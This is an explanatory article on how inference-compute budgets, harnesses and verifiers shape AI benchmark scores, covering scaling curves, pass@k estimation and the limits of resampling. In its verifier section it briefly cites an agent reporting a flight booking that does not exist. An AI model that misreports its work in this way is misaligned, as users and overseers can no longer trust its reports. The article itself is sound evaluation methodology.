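# Measuring AI ability with large inference budgets: what expensive problem solving can and cannot show

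## What inference compute is and how it changes a test score

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task, as distinct from training compute, which the developer uses to produce the model. For most of the history of language models, developers improved results mainly by increasing training compute. Since late 2024, they have also done so by increasing inference compute, because the same model often solves more problems when it can work longer on each one. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two approaches to an employer's choice between giving staff more years of training and giving them more time for each task.

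A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually yields one number per model. That number also depends on how much inference compute the testers allowed, which many publications leave out, making scores harder to interpret. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked 61 published sources of benchmark results. They report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that 42 of the sources stated no limit on the amount of text the model could process.

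### Tokens, harness and verifier

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Every token takes computation, so testers usually measure inference compute by counting tokens. The count is a rough measure because a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. It includes the text that goes into the model (input tokens), the text that comes out (output tokens) and the working that many current models write out before they answer (reasoning tokens, which providers bill as output). A token budget is the most tokens a model may read and write on one attempt or one task. Testers can use the budget for one long attempt, which is serial compute, or divide it among several separate attempts, which is parallel compute. Making more attempts raises pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

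A model on its own only turns text into more text. To run programs or open files, it needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, manages the model's memory and controls when the work stops. The model and harness together make an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that any test of an agent tests both, so a poor harness can lower a good model's score.

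A verifier must then decide whether the answer is correct. The verifier may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should), a proof checker, a human expert or another model. A good verifier checks the outcome instead of relying on the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the booking database holds no reservation. Verifiers also make mistakes. On one airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark marked the run as a failure.

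### One run under two caps

For example, an agent might have to repair a fault in a program that handles dates, with a set of unit tests hidden from the agent as the verifier. The harness first sends the model 5,000 tokens: the instructions, a list of tools and some of the code. The model reasons about the fault and calls a tool, such as a command that runs the program with 29 February as the input. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model has no other memory of earlier steps. This is one turn, and each turn is assumed here to add 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half of them written by the model.

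Most of the token count comes from re-reading. By the end of turn 40, the model has written only 20,000 tokens but read 980,000, because it re-reads the growing conversation on every turn. The total is 1 million. By then the agent has changed the wrong function and has only begun to identify the mistake. By turn 80, it has found and repaired the real fault, run some checks of its own and submitted an answer that passes the unit tests. The total is now 3.6 million tokens.

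With a cap of 10 million tokens, this run scores 1. With a cap of 1 million, the harness stops the agent after turn 40 and the verifier receives a half-repaired program, so the tests fail and the run scores 0. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the institute's test software, a run that reaches its limit ends early without an error, and the software still scores it, "nearly always" as incorrect. In a table of results, this 0 looks the same as the 0 of a model that worked to the end and got the answer wrong. In practice, testers commonly allow 1 million tokens on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematical problems, and the seven-benchmark study by McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million.

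The effect of a cap also depends on which tokens it counts. A limit of 1 million output tokens would never have stopped this agent, which wrote only 40,000. AISI's software counts every token by default, but a tester can set it to count only output tokens or a weighted mix. Cost in money is a separate measure. The documentation gives example prices for the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 80 turns cost about $7.50. If the provider stores the conversation between turns, the same run costs just under $1, at example prices of $2.50 per million tokens to store it and $0.10 per million to read it again.

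### What the model did and what it is able to do

The 0 under the smaller cap records what the model did in one set of conditions, but people who consult a test score usually want to know what the model can do. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that ability through better prompts, tools and harness, extra compute, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, classify failures by whether more elicitation would fix them. A "spurious" failure, such as one caused by a harness bug that cuts off the instructions, is easy to fix and is weak evidence about ability. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. A "tradeoffs" failure has a simple fix that would help on this task but might hurt performance on others. Testers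 should fix spurious failures and rerun the task. They should count real failures in the score if they have already tried in good faith to remove such failures on a separate set of practice tasks.

Token budget problems can fall into any of these categories. METR classes a failure as spurious if an incorrect token limit stopped the run early. If an agent runs out of tokens because it checks each step very carefully, the failure is a tradeoff, because the same care helps elsewhere. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need has a real weakness. When a run hits its cap and scores 0, someone therefore has to read the record of the run to interpret the score. METR described its scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested the categories in experiments.

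METR says it aims to find out what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work on it. How much work is plausible depends on who might use the model and for what, so elicitation doesn't arrive at one fixed level of ability.

### The inference-scaling curve

A tester who keeps a running token count does not have to choose between the two caps. For each run, record the token count at which it first succeeds. The inference-scaling curve at budget *t* is the share of runs that have succeeded by *t*. In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, for *N* runs,

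S(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ · **1**(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here sᵢ is the final score of run *i* (1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task), κᵢ is the token count at which the run first reaches that score, and **1**(…) equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, five runs at the date-handling task each have a cap of 10 million tokens. The first succeeds at 300,000 tokens, the second at 800,000, the third at 3.6 million (the run described above) and the fourth at 7 million. The fifth reaches the cap without succeeding.

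| Budget *t* (tokens) | Runs that have succeeded by *t* | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 500,000 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 1 million | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 5 million | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 10 million | 4 of 5 | 80% |

One tester could honestly publish a score of 40% for this agent and another 80%. The data don't show what the score would be at 20 million tokens, because the fifth run might have succeeded at 11 million, or never. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that a score measured while the curve is still rising is a lower bound. When more compute adds almost nothing, the curve has reached a plateau, though only for the harness and rules that the testers used. With five runs, each success moves the curve by 20 percentage points, so real studies average over many tasks.

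The curve can never fall, because a run counts as a success once the model submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. A user without a verifier might well be left with the wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues examined this in tests where the model wasn't told whether it was right. Success rates dropped on most benchmarks when they counted only the first submission, or only the last.

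Reading the 1-million-token score off a run with a 10-million-token cap also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller cap. Some harnesses show the model how much of its budget remains, and a model shown that it had only 1 million tokens might have tried a quicker method. Its score at that cap could then be higher or lower than the one read off the curve.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

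Budgets range from tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds of millions, partly because tasks differ so much in length. AISI estimates that in software and cybersecurity, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work, with wide variation around the trend. Because budgets vary so much, most charts use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by ten. On a linear axis ending at 100 million tokens, everything below 1 million would fit in the first hundredth of the width.

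A logarithmic compute axis can make progress look steady even when each gain takes far more compute than the last. Suppose that an agent solves 30% of tasks at 100,000 tokens, 40% at 1 million, 50% at 10 million and 60% at 100 million. The four points lie on a straight line, but the first gain of ten points took an extra 900,000 tokens per attempt, the next took 9 million and the last 90 million. Ord's central complaint in his essay for Forethought is that a straight line on such a chart means compute has to grow exponentially to keep producing the same improvement. Compute grows like this when someone simply tries the most basic approach over and over, although Ord grants that refined methods can also need exponentially more compute. The line cannot stay straight forever, because no score can pass 100%, and over a wide enough range it bends into an S.

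Ord also considers how a better system's curve might differ on the chart. If the curve only shifts left, the system reaches the same scores at a constant fraction of the old cost, which he considers a modest gain. He would be more impressed by a steeper curve, or by one that levels off at a higher score.

Even if the cost of better results rises exponentially, those results may not stay unaffordable for long. In January 2025, Ord estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the compute cost of a given result falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a tenfold increase in cost in less than two years.

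### From game programs to o1

Programs used extra computation to make better decisions long before language models existed. Chess programs, for example, look further ahead when they have more time for a move. In 2015 a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. Noam Brown, who helped build it and now works at OpenAI, presents planning during play as what it lacked (Brown 2026, slides in *RL for LLMs*). A successor that planned in this way beat professionals in 2017. The Go program AlphaGo Zero also relied on a search through possible moves during the game for its superhuman strength. Language models had no comparably general method until OpenAI announced its model o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The model runs no explicit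 search algorithm, but *o1 a technical primer* describes its long reasoning as an implicit search. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included a chart on which o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, rose roughly in step with the logarithm of inference compute. The compute axis had no numbers, so outsiders could not tell how much compute a given accuracy required. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the answer was chosen by vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Runs have since become much longer. By Brown's account, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes, and by 2026 harnesses kept models working for days or weeks.

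In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute. The curves would show how a score changes with compute, but readers would still have to decide what any one point is evidence of. A success at 100 million tokens may reveal an ability that tests with smaller budgets missed, or it may be due largely to a lucky attempt or to a verifier that accepted a wrong answer. A failure at 1 million tokens may reflect a limit of the model or only a limit of the budget.

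## Deciding what the result should show, and how much to spend

A tester has to choose a budget before the first run, and the right budget depends on what the result is for. People use capability tests to answer at least four questions: whether the model can do a task at any price, what an actor with a given sum could get from it, what it will do in ordinary use, and whether it is better than another model. Which failures should count also depends on the question.

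### Four questions and their budgets

To learn whether a model can do something at any price, testers raise the budget until the score stops rising or their money runs out. They also use the best harness they can build and allow as many attempts as they can pay for.

When a test is meant to show what an actor with a given sum could do, the budget is that sum. The tester imagines a criminal group, a company or a government and spends the money as that actor would, on one long run or many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues consider both ends of the inference-scaling curve informative, because the high end shows what well-funded actors could achieve with the model and the low end shows what people with little money could.

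To measure performance in ordinary use, the tester runs the product with its normal harness and limits, without oracle feedback (telling the model during the test whether its answer is correct). The tester scores the answer a user would receive, and counts refusals and breakdowns because a customer would meet them too. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on security work, refusals dominated the scores of some models on hacking exercises, and failures at the provider's end lowered the results of another model, MiniMax M3. Both belong in a score for ordinary use, but neither is evidence that the model lacks the skill.

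Comparing two models requires the same budget for both, but that budget can be small. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, allows one attempt, at most five steps and no extended reasoning on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises divided into subtasks. It accepts OpenAI's published pass@12 scores as upper bounds for judging risk, but objects to plotting them beside scores from a single attempt at a fixed budget.

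A small budget can separate models better than a large one. METR's (2026) survey of capability metrics cites an AISI analysis that kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because success rates without it were too high to calculate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The survey also describes the reverse approach, which fixes a score and measures the resources each model uses to reach it. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both completed 54.55% of tasks, but Opus did so at 37% of Fable's token cost.

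### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

A correct answer at 100 million tokens shows that this model, with this harness, can solve the task with that much compute, even if later runs fail. The success is a lower bound on ability, provided that the verifier was right and the model hadn't already seen the answer. But one success doesn't show that the model can solve the task reliably. To guard against flukes, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two independent runs had solved it.

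A failure shows much less than a success does. If a model fails a task in all five of its runs, its true chance of success per run could still be as high as 45%, because a model with that chance would fail all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Besides bad luck, which is all this calculation covers, the recorded failures may be due to too small a budget, a poor harness, a faulty verifier or the model's refusal to do the task.

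Recording unfinished runs separately from wrong answers is useful because a wrong answer given with tokens to spare is better evidence of a model's limits than a run that the harness cut off. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) does this for ten model configurations at a range of token budgets. But a run that hits the cap might not have succeeded with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model identified only as Model E hit the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate.

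A failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability when its performance has leveled off over a wide range of budgets, the testers have tried seriously to elicit the ability, and the records of the failed runs rule out refusals and broken tools as the cause.

### Why ability needs a limit on spending

The question of what a model can do at any price has a useless answer if taken literally. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect verifier checks every answer. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as *k* grows.

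| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If a model has a nonzero chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. This is true even of a program that prints random six-digit numbers. If the answer to a mathematical problem is a six-digit number, the program has about a one-in-a-million chance of printing it on each attempt, and with a perfect verifier it will eventually find the answer. The program does no mathematics, so all the information about which number is right comes from the verifier.

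Real systems show a milder version of this. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), quoted in METR's survey, report that AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved close to 0% of problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

A spending limit restores the difference between models. The survey describes cost-of-pass, which Erol and colleagues (2025) defined as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. It equals the expected cost of one correct answer when each retry is independent. At $1 per attempt, the cost-of-pass is $1 million for the one-in-a-million model and $10 for a model that succeeds one time in ten. Given $1,000 each, the first almost certainly fails and the second almost certainly succeeds. A claim about ability therefore needs to include a budget and the success rate within it.

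### The unknown ceiling

In June 2026, Noam Brown claimed that nobody knows the ceiling of current models because measuring it costs too much. This fits the case he makes against single scores in his conference talk. Results from McFadyen and colleagues support the claim for some tasks but not others. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens per run. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found that performance plateaued for models from every release period it studied, although the largest useful budget grew over time.

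With unlimited attempts and a perfect verifier, the literal ceiling is 100% for any model that has a non-zero chance of solving each problem. So Brown's claim is more useful if it is about budgets that somebody might really spend but no tester has tried.

One objection is that ability at extreme cost matters little in practice, because nobody will pay for it when a person would do the work for less. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) interprets the current evidence as showing that agents can either do a task more cheaply than humans or can't do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. If he is right, very large budgets would seldom reveal any further ability.

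An experiment METR (2026) published in July is consistent with this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. METR looked for each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human would make as much progress for the same money. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

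The objection is strongest for ordinary use. It is weaker for someone who values the result at far more than the wages of the people who might have produced it, or who can't hire such people. Falling prices weaken it too. At Ord's rough estimate of a fourfold fall each year, a result that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. The NanoGPT experiment also covers only one problem and used a harness that METR itself considered inefficient.

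### "Adequate labor"

Testers still need a rule for when to stop spending, and Joel Becker of METR, writing as joelbkr, proposes one in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*. An AI has had adequate labor if it could use tokens until its performance plateaued or, for people who care about cost, until it had cost more than a human doing the same task. The plateau rule suits testers who want to know what a model can do at all, while the cost rule suits an employer choosing between an agent and a person.

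Becker argues that several benchmarks fall short of this standard. On PostTrainBench, an agent has 10 hours and one GPU (a processor for AI work) to improve an existing language model by training it further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Even a full 10-hour run would have cost far less than developers spent on the official versions of the models being trained, which are the benchmark's only human comparison.

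On PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Researchers with doctoral training scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. Becker accepts that giving agents less time may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best models levelled off after a few hours, but expects newer models to make better use of a larger budget. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. By its creator's estimate, each would probably take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars of labour, while an agent's run costs at most a few dollars.

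These examples show a gap in spending. Becker's claim about how far scores would rise if someone closed it is still a prediction. The link between longer runs and higher scores on PostTrainBench doesn't settle the question, because a run that is going well may also last longer. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found a different pattern on software repairs. They ran each agent four times on each problem and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often in the expensive runs. This comparison has the opposite weakness, because a run that is going badly may also last longer.

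A direct test would make the agents keep working. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) did this on 14 open-ended problems. Each agent had a target of 100 million tokens per problem, and the testers resumed the same session when an agent stopped early.

Becker's rule also needs a working definition of a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues measured growth over the last doubling of the budget and called it weak if the curve was rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. This test is unreliable on small benchmarks. Their FrontierMath set had 12 tasks with five runs each per feedback condition, so one extra success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points, enough for the curve to count as still rising.

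The human-cost rule has a different gap. Nobody knows what a human would charge to solve a mathematical problem that no human has solved.

### Tokens, dollars, hours and human cost

Testers can state a budget in several units, and each distorts the comparison differently. Tokens are easy to count, and the count doesn't change when a provider changes its prices. But it treats all tokens alike, regardless of model size or token type. In the study by Bai and colleagues, one output token from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost roughly 80 times as much as one token that the model re-read from storage.

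Dollars put these differences on one scale and are the natural unit for anyone with a fixed budget. But providers set list prices for commercial reasons, so the cost of a run can change while the model stays the same. The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a result. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where language models controlled robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the models compared but cost $93.30 per successful task, compared with $18.90 and $11.20 for the others.

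Wall-clock time matters when a result is urgent, but it depends on how fast the provider's servers are and how many agents work at once. A hundred agents working for an hour use about a hundred times the compute of one agent working for the same time. More time also doesn't guarantee more finished work. On *EverydayBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna ran more than twice as long in the Qwen Code harness as in the Pi harness, but completed 13% of tasks in Qwen Code and 21% in Pi.

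Agents with the same limit on attempts can use different numbers of tokens. *FC-SWE* (2026) allowed versions of a coding agent several attempts at each of 500 tasks and stopped after the first success. With a limit of five attempts, the original version used about 8.2 million tokens per task. A version with extra training used 6.3 million, because it succeeded more often and so needed fewer attempts.

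Human-cost equivalent expresses spending as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses it to separate two reasons that spending rises. If an agent spends $5 on a job that would cost $100 from a person and $50 on a job that would cost $1,000, the share is 5% both times, and the agent is doing a bigger job. If it spends $50 on the $100 job, the share is 50%, and the extra compute is buying performance at a worse rate. Ord applies the same comparison to trends. If the size of the tasks that agents can complete and the cost of completing them both grow threefold a year, agents stay equally competitive with humans, but if costs grow faster, agents become less competitive.

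The weak point of this unit is the estimate of human cost. For NanoGPT, METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR called these figures highly uncertain.

### What to count

Whatever the unit, the total should include everything the result required. For the model itself, this means input, output and reasoning tokens, as well as cached tokens (the stored conversation that the model re-reads at a discount). Leaving out cached tokens because each one is cheap would be a serious mistake. Bai and colleagues found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading them accounted for the largest part of both the token count and the bill.

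McFadyen and colleagues exclude judge tokens, which a second model uses to check answers, from their budgets and curves. That makes sense when the judge only marks the final answer, because marking is part of the test and not of the work. But in the runs with oracle feedback, the model used the judge's verdicts to decide whether to continue, and a user who wanted the same help would have to pay for the judge's tokens.

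The total should also include failed runs. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that every model solved with 100 that every model failed. Models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks, but the increase was less than half a million for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. A cost figure based only on successes would therefore understate the cost of using Kimi-K2.

The computing jobs an agent launches can cost more than running the agent itself. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the cost, so counting only tokens would have missed most of it.

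It is easy to forget the cost of human hours, including the time people spend building the harness, writing prompts and checking answers. For example, if an attempt costs $8 and succeeds one time in four, the cost-of-pass is $32. If an expert who charges $150 an hour also spends half an hour checking each answer, each attempt costs $83 and each correct answer costs $332, about 90% of which pays for checking.

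### Longer tasks need more tokens

A token budget that is generous for a short task may be far too small for a long one. AISI compared token use with human working time on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking exercises of its own. For each task, it used the lowest token count of any successful run in the data. Even by this measure, tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, which suggests that the increase comes at least partly from the work itself rather than from wasteful runs.

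A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model would have failed, and the results would not have shown which ones could complete it with more tokens.

How fast the need for tokens grows is less clear, because AISI's published figures seem inconsistent. The institute describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7–1.0. If tokens are proportional to human time raised to that power, a task that takes twice as long needs at most about twice as many tokens. But AISI's rounded estimates rise from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to billions for a week. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about a millionfold increase in tokens for a 2,400-fold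 increase in time, which implies an exponent of about 1.8.

The exponent might instead apply to tokens, so that human time is proportional to tokens raised to the power 0.7–1.0. The table compares the possibilities, assuming a one-minute task takes 3,000 tokens.

| Human time | AISI's rounded examples | Tokens ∝ time^0.7 | Tokens ∝ time^1.0 | Time ∝ tokens^0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | thousands | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
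| 1 hour | millions | 53,000 | 180,000 | 1 million |
| 40 hours | billions | 700,000 | 7.2 million | 200 million |

The last column matches the example for an hour and comes much closer to the one for a week. *Think Fast* (2026) fits the relationship in that direction, though it measured reasoning tokens and used a different kind of time horizon. It reports a slope of 0.85 for time against tokens, so a tenfold longer horizon goes with about 15 times as many tokens. However, AISI itself describes compute as scaling "in proportion to" human time, which suggests the first reading.

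AISI said the technical work behind its exponent was forthcoming. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be one of those papers, but its abstract gives no exponent relating tokens to human time. The discrepancy remains unresolved, and it matters for planning because estimates for a week-long task range from under a million tokens to billions.

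The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rose as human time went from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. In Bai and colleagues' data, experts' estimates of repair time only weakly predicted token use. About 7% of the repairs that experts put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair they put at over an hour.

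It is therefore safer to base a cap on pilot runs of the tasks themselves than on any formula. The cap also needs to be higher than a typical run requires, because token use varies between runs. When Bai and colleagues repeated the same task with the same agent, the highest token count was generally about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases runs on one task differed by a factor of 30.

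## Repeated attempts and the checker that picks the answer

When a tester divides the budget among separate attempts, which AISI has compared with single long runs, elementary probability gives the expected gain. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The calculation for the one-in-a-million model therefore has the general form

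pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so pass@100 is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. The formula applies when every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, but not when the agent can read its earlier attempts and learn from them.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

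Testers don't know *p* exactly, so they estimate pass@k from a sample of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives estimates that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) showed. Suppose the true *p* is 0.5 and a tester makes two runs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The formula gives 0 if both runs fail, 0.75 if exactly one succeeds, and 1 if both succeed. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the average estimate is 0.625.

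Their alternative starts from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded, and calculates what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. In the two-run example, the estimate is 0 if both runs fail and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.75, the true value. With ten runs and two successes, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

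The estimator needs at least *k* runs, so 100 runs are too few to estimate pass@1,000. It is also right only on average. A model with *p* = 0.01 has a 37% chance of failing all 100 runs, and the estimate of pass@100 is then 0 instead of 63%. Such errors tend to cancel out over a large benchmark, but the result for a single hard problem can be this far off.

### Why an average success rate misleads

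Testers have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, rather than calculate it from the benchmark's average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has *p* = 0.1 on half of the tasks and *p* = 0.001 on the other half. Its pass@1 is about 5%, as it would be for a model with *p* = 0.05 on every task, but the two models' success rates rise very differently with more attempts.

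| Attempts | Tasks with p = 0.1 | Tasks with p = 0.001 | Average of the two halves | Every task at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

A mix of easier and harder tasks can also create a false plateau. In this example, going from 50 to 100 attempts adds less than 3 percentage points, because the model has already solved nearly all the easier tasks but few of the harder ones, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds 12 points.

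Real benchmarks contain problems of many difficulty levels, which smooths out the steps. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle about such curves. The failure rate on any one problem should fall exponentially, since each new attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − *p*. But researchers had found that average results over whole benchmarks improved much more slowly, along a power law, where each doubling of attempts removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures.

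A benchmark's average failure rate can fall slowly with more attempts even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. Suppose *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the benchmark. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. For a single problem with *p* = 0.1, the failure rate drops from 35% after 10 attempts to 0.003% after 100. After *k* attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with *p* well above 1/*k* and hardly any with *p* well below it, so new successes come mostly from problems with *p* near 1/*k*. The average keeps improving smoothly as long as there are problems at every level of difficulty.

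Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a power law at large *k* requires the distribution of *p* to follow a power law near zero. They tested this explanation with the Pythia family of open models on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Performance on each problem improved exponentially with *k*, while the average across problems followed a power law. The shape of a pass@k curve therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains as well as on the model's ability.

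### Coverage and selection

The data for that check came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied models making up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Its best-known result is for SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43%. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% for $10.80 in total, compared with 26.7% for $51 from one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the study is still useful for its distinction between producing a correct answer and identifying it among the attempts.

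Coverage, which pass@k measures, is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Selection is picking out that attempt. SWE-bench selects using tests that come from the project's own fix for the bug. A programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests, so the 56% measures coverage and may be well above what that programmer would get.

On MATH, coverage by Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without the answer key, using a majority vote, a model trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by those scores. The best result among these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. A majority vote can't benefit from rare successes, since a correct answer that turns up in 1% of attempts will almost never be the most common one.

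Extra attempts don't always raise coverage either. All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

The gap between coverage and selection persists with newer systems. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the runs of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With a perfect selector, the pool would solve 98.9% of the tasks. Ordinary model judges miss most of this gain, partly because they often give different complex solutions the same score and so can't rank them.

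### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier that occasionally accepts a wrong answer does little damage when most answers are right, but it can be nearly useless when right answers are rare. Suppose each attempt has probability *p* = 0.001 of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the model produces 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

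More attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept an answer, but they don't raise the 9% chance that an accepted answer is right. If the tester stops at the first accepted answer, there is a 67% chance of reaching one within 100 attempts and an almost 100% chance within 1,000. The problem then counts as solved according to the verifier, but the answer still has a 91% chance of being wrong. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept no more than about one in every 9,000 wrong answers.

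Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generalized this into an argument about how far weak models can get by trying again. The highest accuracy a model can reach by resampling is the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts. If a stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt is above that share, the weaker model can't match it, however large its budget. Rejecting a correct answer is less serious than accepting a wrong one, because the model can usually produce another correct answer.

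They tested the argument on short programming tasks. The verifier was the small set of unit tests in each original benchmark, and a much larger set determined whether a program was correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the small set but failed the large one. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and an accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. For several weak models, accuracy would have stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

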